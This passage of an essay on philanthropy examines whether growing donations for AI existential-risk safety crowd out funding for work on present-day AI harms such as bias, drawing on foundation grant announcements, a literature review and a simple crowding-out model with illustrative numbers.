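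The ten foundations were "already investing" the $200 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*, so it wasn't new money. The Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* put it similarly. None of the three announcements gave a period, and $200 million over several years would be much less impressive than the same sum for one year. Making companies answer for racial, social and economic bias was one of many aims, which also included protecting elections, helping workers and developing international rules.

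The second announcement, in October 2025, was more definite. Ten foundations started Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Six of the ten had joined the 2023 pledge, so adding the two sums could count some money twice. Humanity AI's five subjects are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Bias is most visible under security, where the foundations mention automated decisions about credit and lending.

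Humanity AI made its first shared grants in May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $8 million for organisations and $10 million for an open call. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil rights, received $500,000 each. The Council on Foreign Relations received the same amount to analyse AI's consequences for the United States and the world, as did a group that helps colleges use AI responsibly. The largest grant, $3 million, went to a programme to teach people about AI at libraries and give communities more of a say. These may all be good projects, but they suggest that Humanity AI's $500 million will not all go to research on discrimination.

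Humanity AI will spend an average of $100 million a year, less than a fifth of the estimated funding for AI safety in 2025 and about 6% of what the field expects in 2026. These figures understate funding on both sides because they leave out public research money and whatever companies spend on making their products safer or fairer. But donors now give much more to work on existential risk than to work on present-day harms.

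### Does safety research already cover these problems?

If safety research already deals with present-day harms, a grant for it may take less away from work on those harms. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found a lot of research on the problems of existing systems. They started with 2,783 papers, kept 383, nearly all of them peer-reviewed, and sorted these into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where systems fail on messy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers directly about extinction or superintelligence.

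They conclude that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering, as practised for aircraft and medicines, and that people shouldn't equate it with preventing extinction. They also say existential risk remains an important subject.

This is good evidence that a lot of what is called safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but weaker evidence about bias. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Searching for "robust" will turn up plenty of papers about noisy data, but a paper about unfair lending might contain none of the three. They also excluded papers whose results applied only to one narrow use of AI, so an audit of a hiring tool would probably not have qualified. Their eight types include neither discrimination nor hallucination.

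The review also did not check who paid for the papers. Much of this research would have existed without effective altruism, and the search left out online forums and most preprints, where EA-funded researchers publish a lot of their work. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the recent growth in funding. Schmidt Sciences was the review's main funder, and some British public money also supported it. Roytburg and Miller's count is more useful for bias, because they also searched for ethics terms, and only about 9% of the papers they counted used the vocabulary of both camps.

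### Coefficient Giving's call on AI and health

In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest EA donor, offered $10 million to $30 million for work on AI's effects short of catastrophe. Its *Request for Proposals* covers projects on health and incomes, especially those of poor people, in a world that AI has transformed. The money is separate from the donor's fund for catastrophic risks.

The call's examples include a regular survey of how AI affects pay and hours in call centres and content moderation, and research on how poor countries could raise taxes if AI reduces the total wages paid there. The closest example to algorithmic bias is a suggestion to help regulators in poorer countries oversee automated hiring, AI-driven financial services and gig work. The call doesn't mention discrimination or false output.

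Most of the projects are also about the future. Coefficient Giving wants to prepare for large changes that AI may bring, and it excludes projects that simply use today's AI to improve health or education, which it funds separately. It also considers work on poorer countries relatively neglected. A researcher might therefore get a grant to audit hiring software in Nairobi but would probably need another funder to do the same in New York.

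Even the full $30 million is only 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year. But the call shows that the funder can pay for work on AI's less drastic effects without closing its safety programme.

### Estimating the loss per dollar

Suppose donors give an extra $E$ to reduce existential risk. Work on present-day harms would have received $B$ without that extra money, and actually receives

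$$H = B - cE.$$

Here $c$ is the loss in funding for work on present-day harms per extra dollar. A value of 0 means no crowding out, 0.2 means a loss of 20 cents, and 1 means a loss of the whole dollar. A negative value would mean that this work had gained funding.

In this example with invented numbers, funding for existential risk rises from $100 million to $400 million over four years. Without that rise, growing interest in AI would have increased funding for present-day harms from $100 million to $460 million.

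| Year | Existential risk | Present-day harms if c = 0 | If c = 0.2 | If c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $220 million | $200 million | $120 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $340 million | $300 million | $140 million |
| 4 | $400 million | $460 million | $400 million | $160 million |

Funding for present-day harms rises every year in all three columns. In the last column it ends 60% higher than it started, even though it loses $300 million to crowding out in the fourth year alone. So Ford's growing grants can't rule out crowding out, especially since ChatGPT raised interest in AI during the same years.

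The funding figures help show which values of $c$ are believable. Estimated AI safety funding rises from $541 million in 2025 to $1.78 billion in 2026, an increase of $1.24 billion. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year can serve as a rough figure for donations to work on present-day harms. Without the growth in safety funding, that work would have received $1.34 billion in 2026 if $c$ were 1, more than 13 times as much, and about $350 million if $c$ were 0.2. It's hard to think who would have given the extra money in either case. The true total for present-day harms is surely higher than $100 million, but the extra money needed would be the same.

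A better way to estimate $c$ is to ask what each donor would have done instead. About $980 million of the growth comes from donors with ties to EA or a focus on existential risk. In Tallinn's 2025 round, 0.5% of the money went to work that was only about present-day harms. If these donors would otherwise have given such work twice that share, or 1%, of their extra money, then it lost about $10 million.

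The other $260 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which have broader interests. If 20% of it would otherwise have gone to work on present-day harms, that work loses another $52 million. The total loss is then $62 million, or 5 cents per extra dollar, and more than four-fifths of it is due to donors who aren't effective altruists.

The 1% and the 20% are guesses, and readers can substitute their own. Even small values of $c$ matter because safety funding is so much larger than funding for work on bias. The estimated $10 million lost from EA-linked donors is about as much as all the grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR described above, which span more than seven years. Even if 99% of the money would never have gone to present-day harms, the remaining 1% could have transformed a group like DAIR.

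The estimate also ignores how other foundations respond. The 2023 pledge is weak evidence that their response can help work on present-day harms. Harris made her speech on a trip to the Bletchley summit, which Britain held because of fears about advanced AI, and the foundations used the occasion to announce their own priorities. If that brought in any new money, it would lower $c$, though much of the $200 million was already committed.

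The Packard Foundation may be an example of the opposite. It joined both the 2023 pledge and Humanity AI, and it also supports METR. Packard's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which leading scientists discuss how to reduce AI's risks. The first $300,000, in 2025, came from Packard's budget for special initiatives. The other $150,000, in 2026, came from its budget for "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", to which a group that fights discrimination might expect to apply.

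If that budget was fixed, $150,000 that could have paid for work on rights went to AI safety, but if Packard enlarged it to make room, no other work lost funding. Packard's staff would know which happened and which proposal was next on the list. A researcher who asked the ten foundations in Humanity AI whether their budgets were fixed and which proposals were next would learn more about crowding out than by adding up grants.
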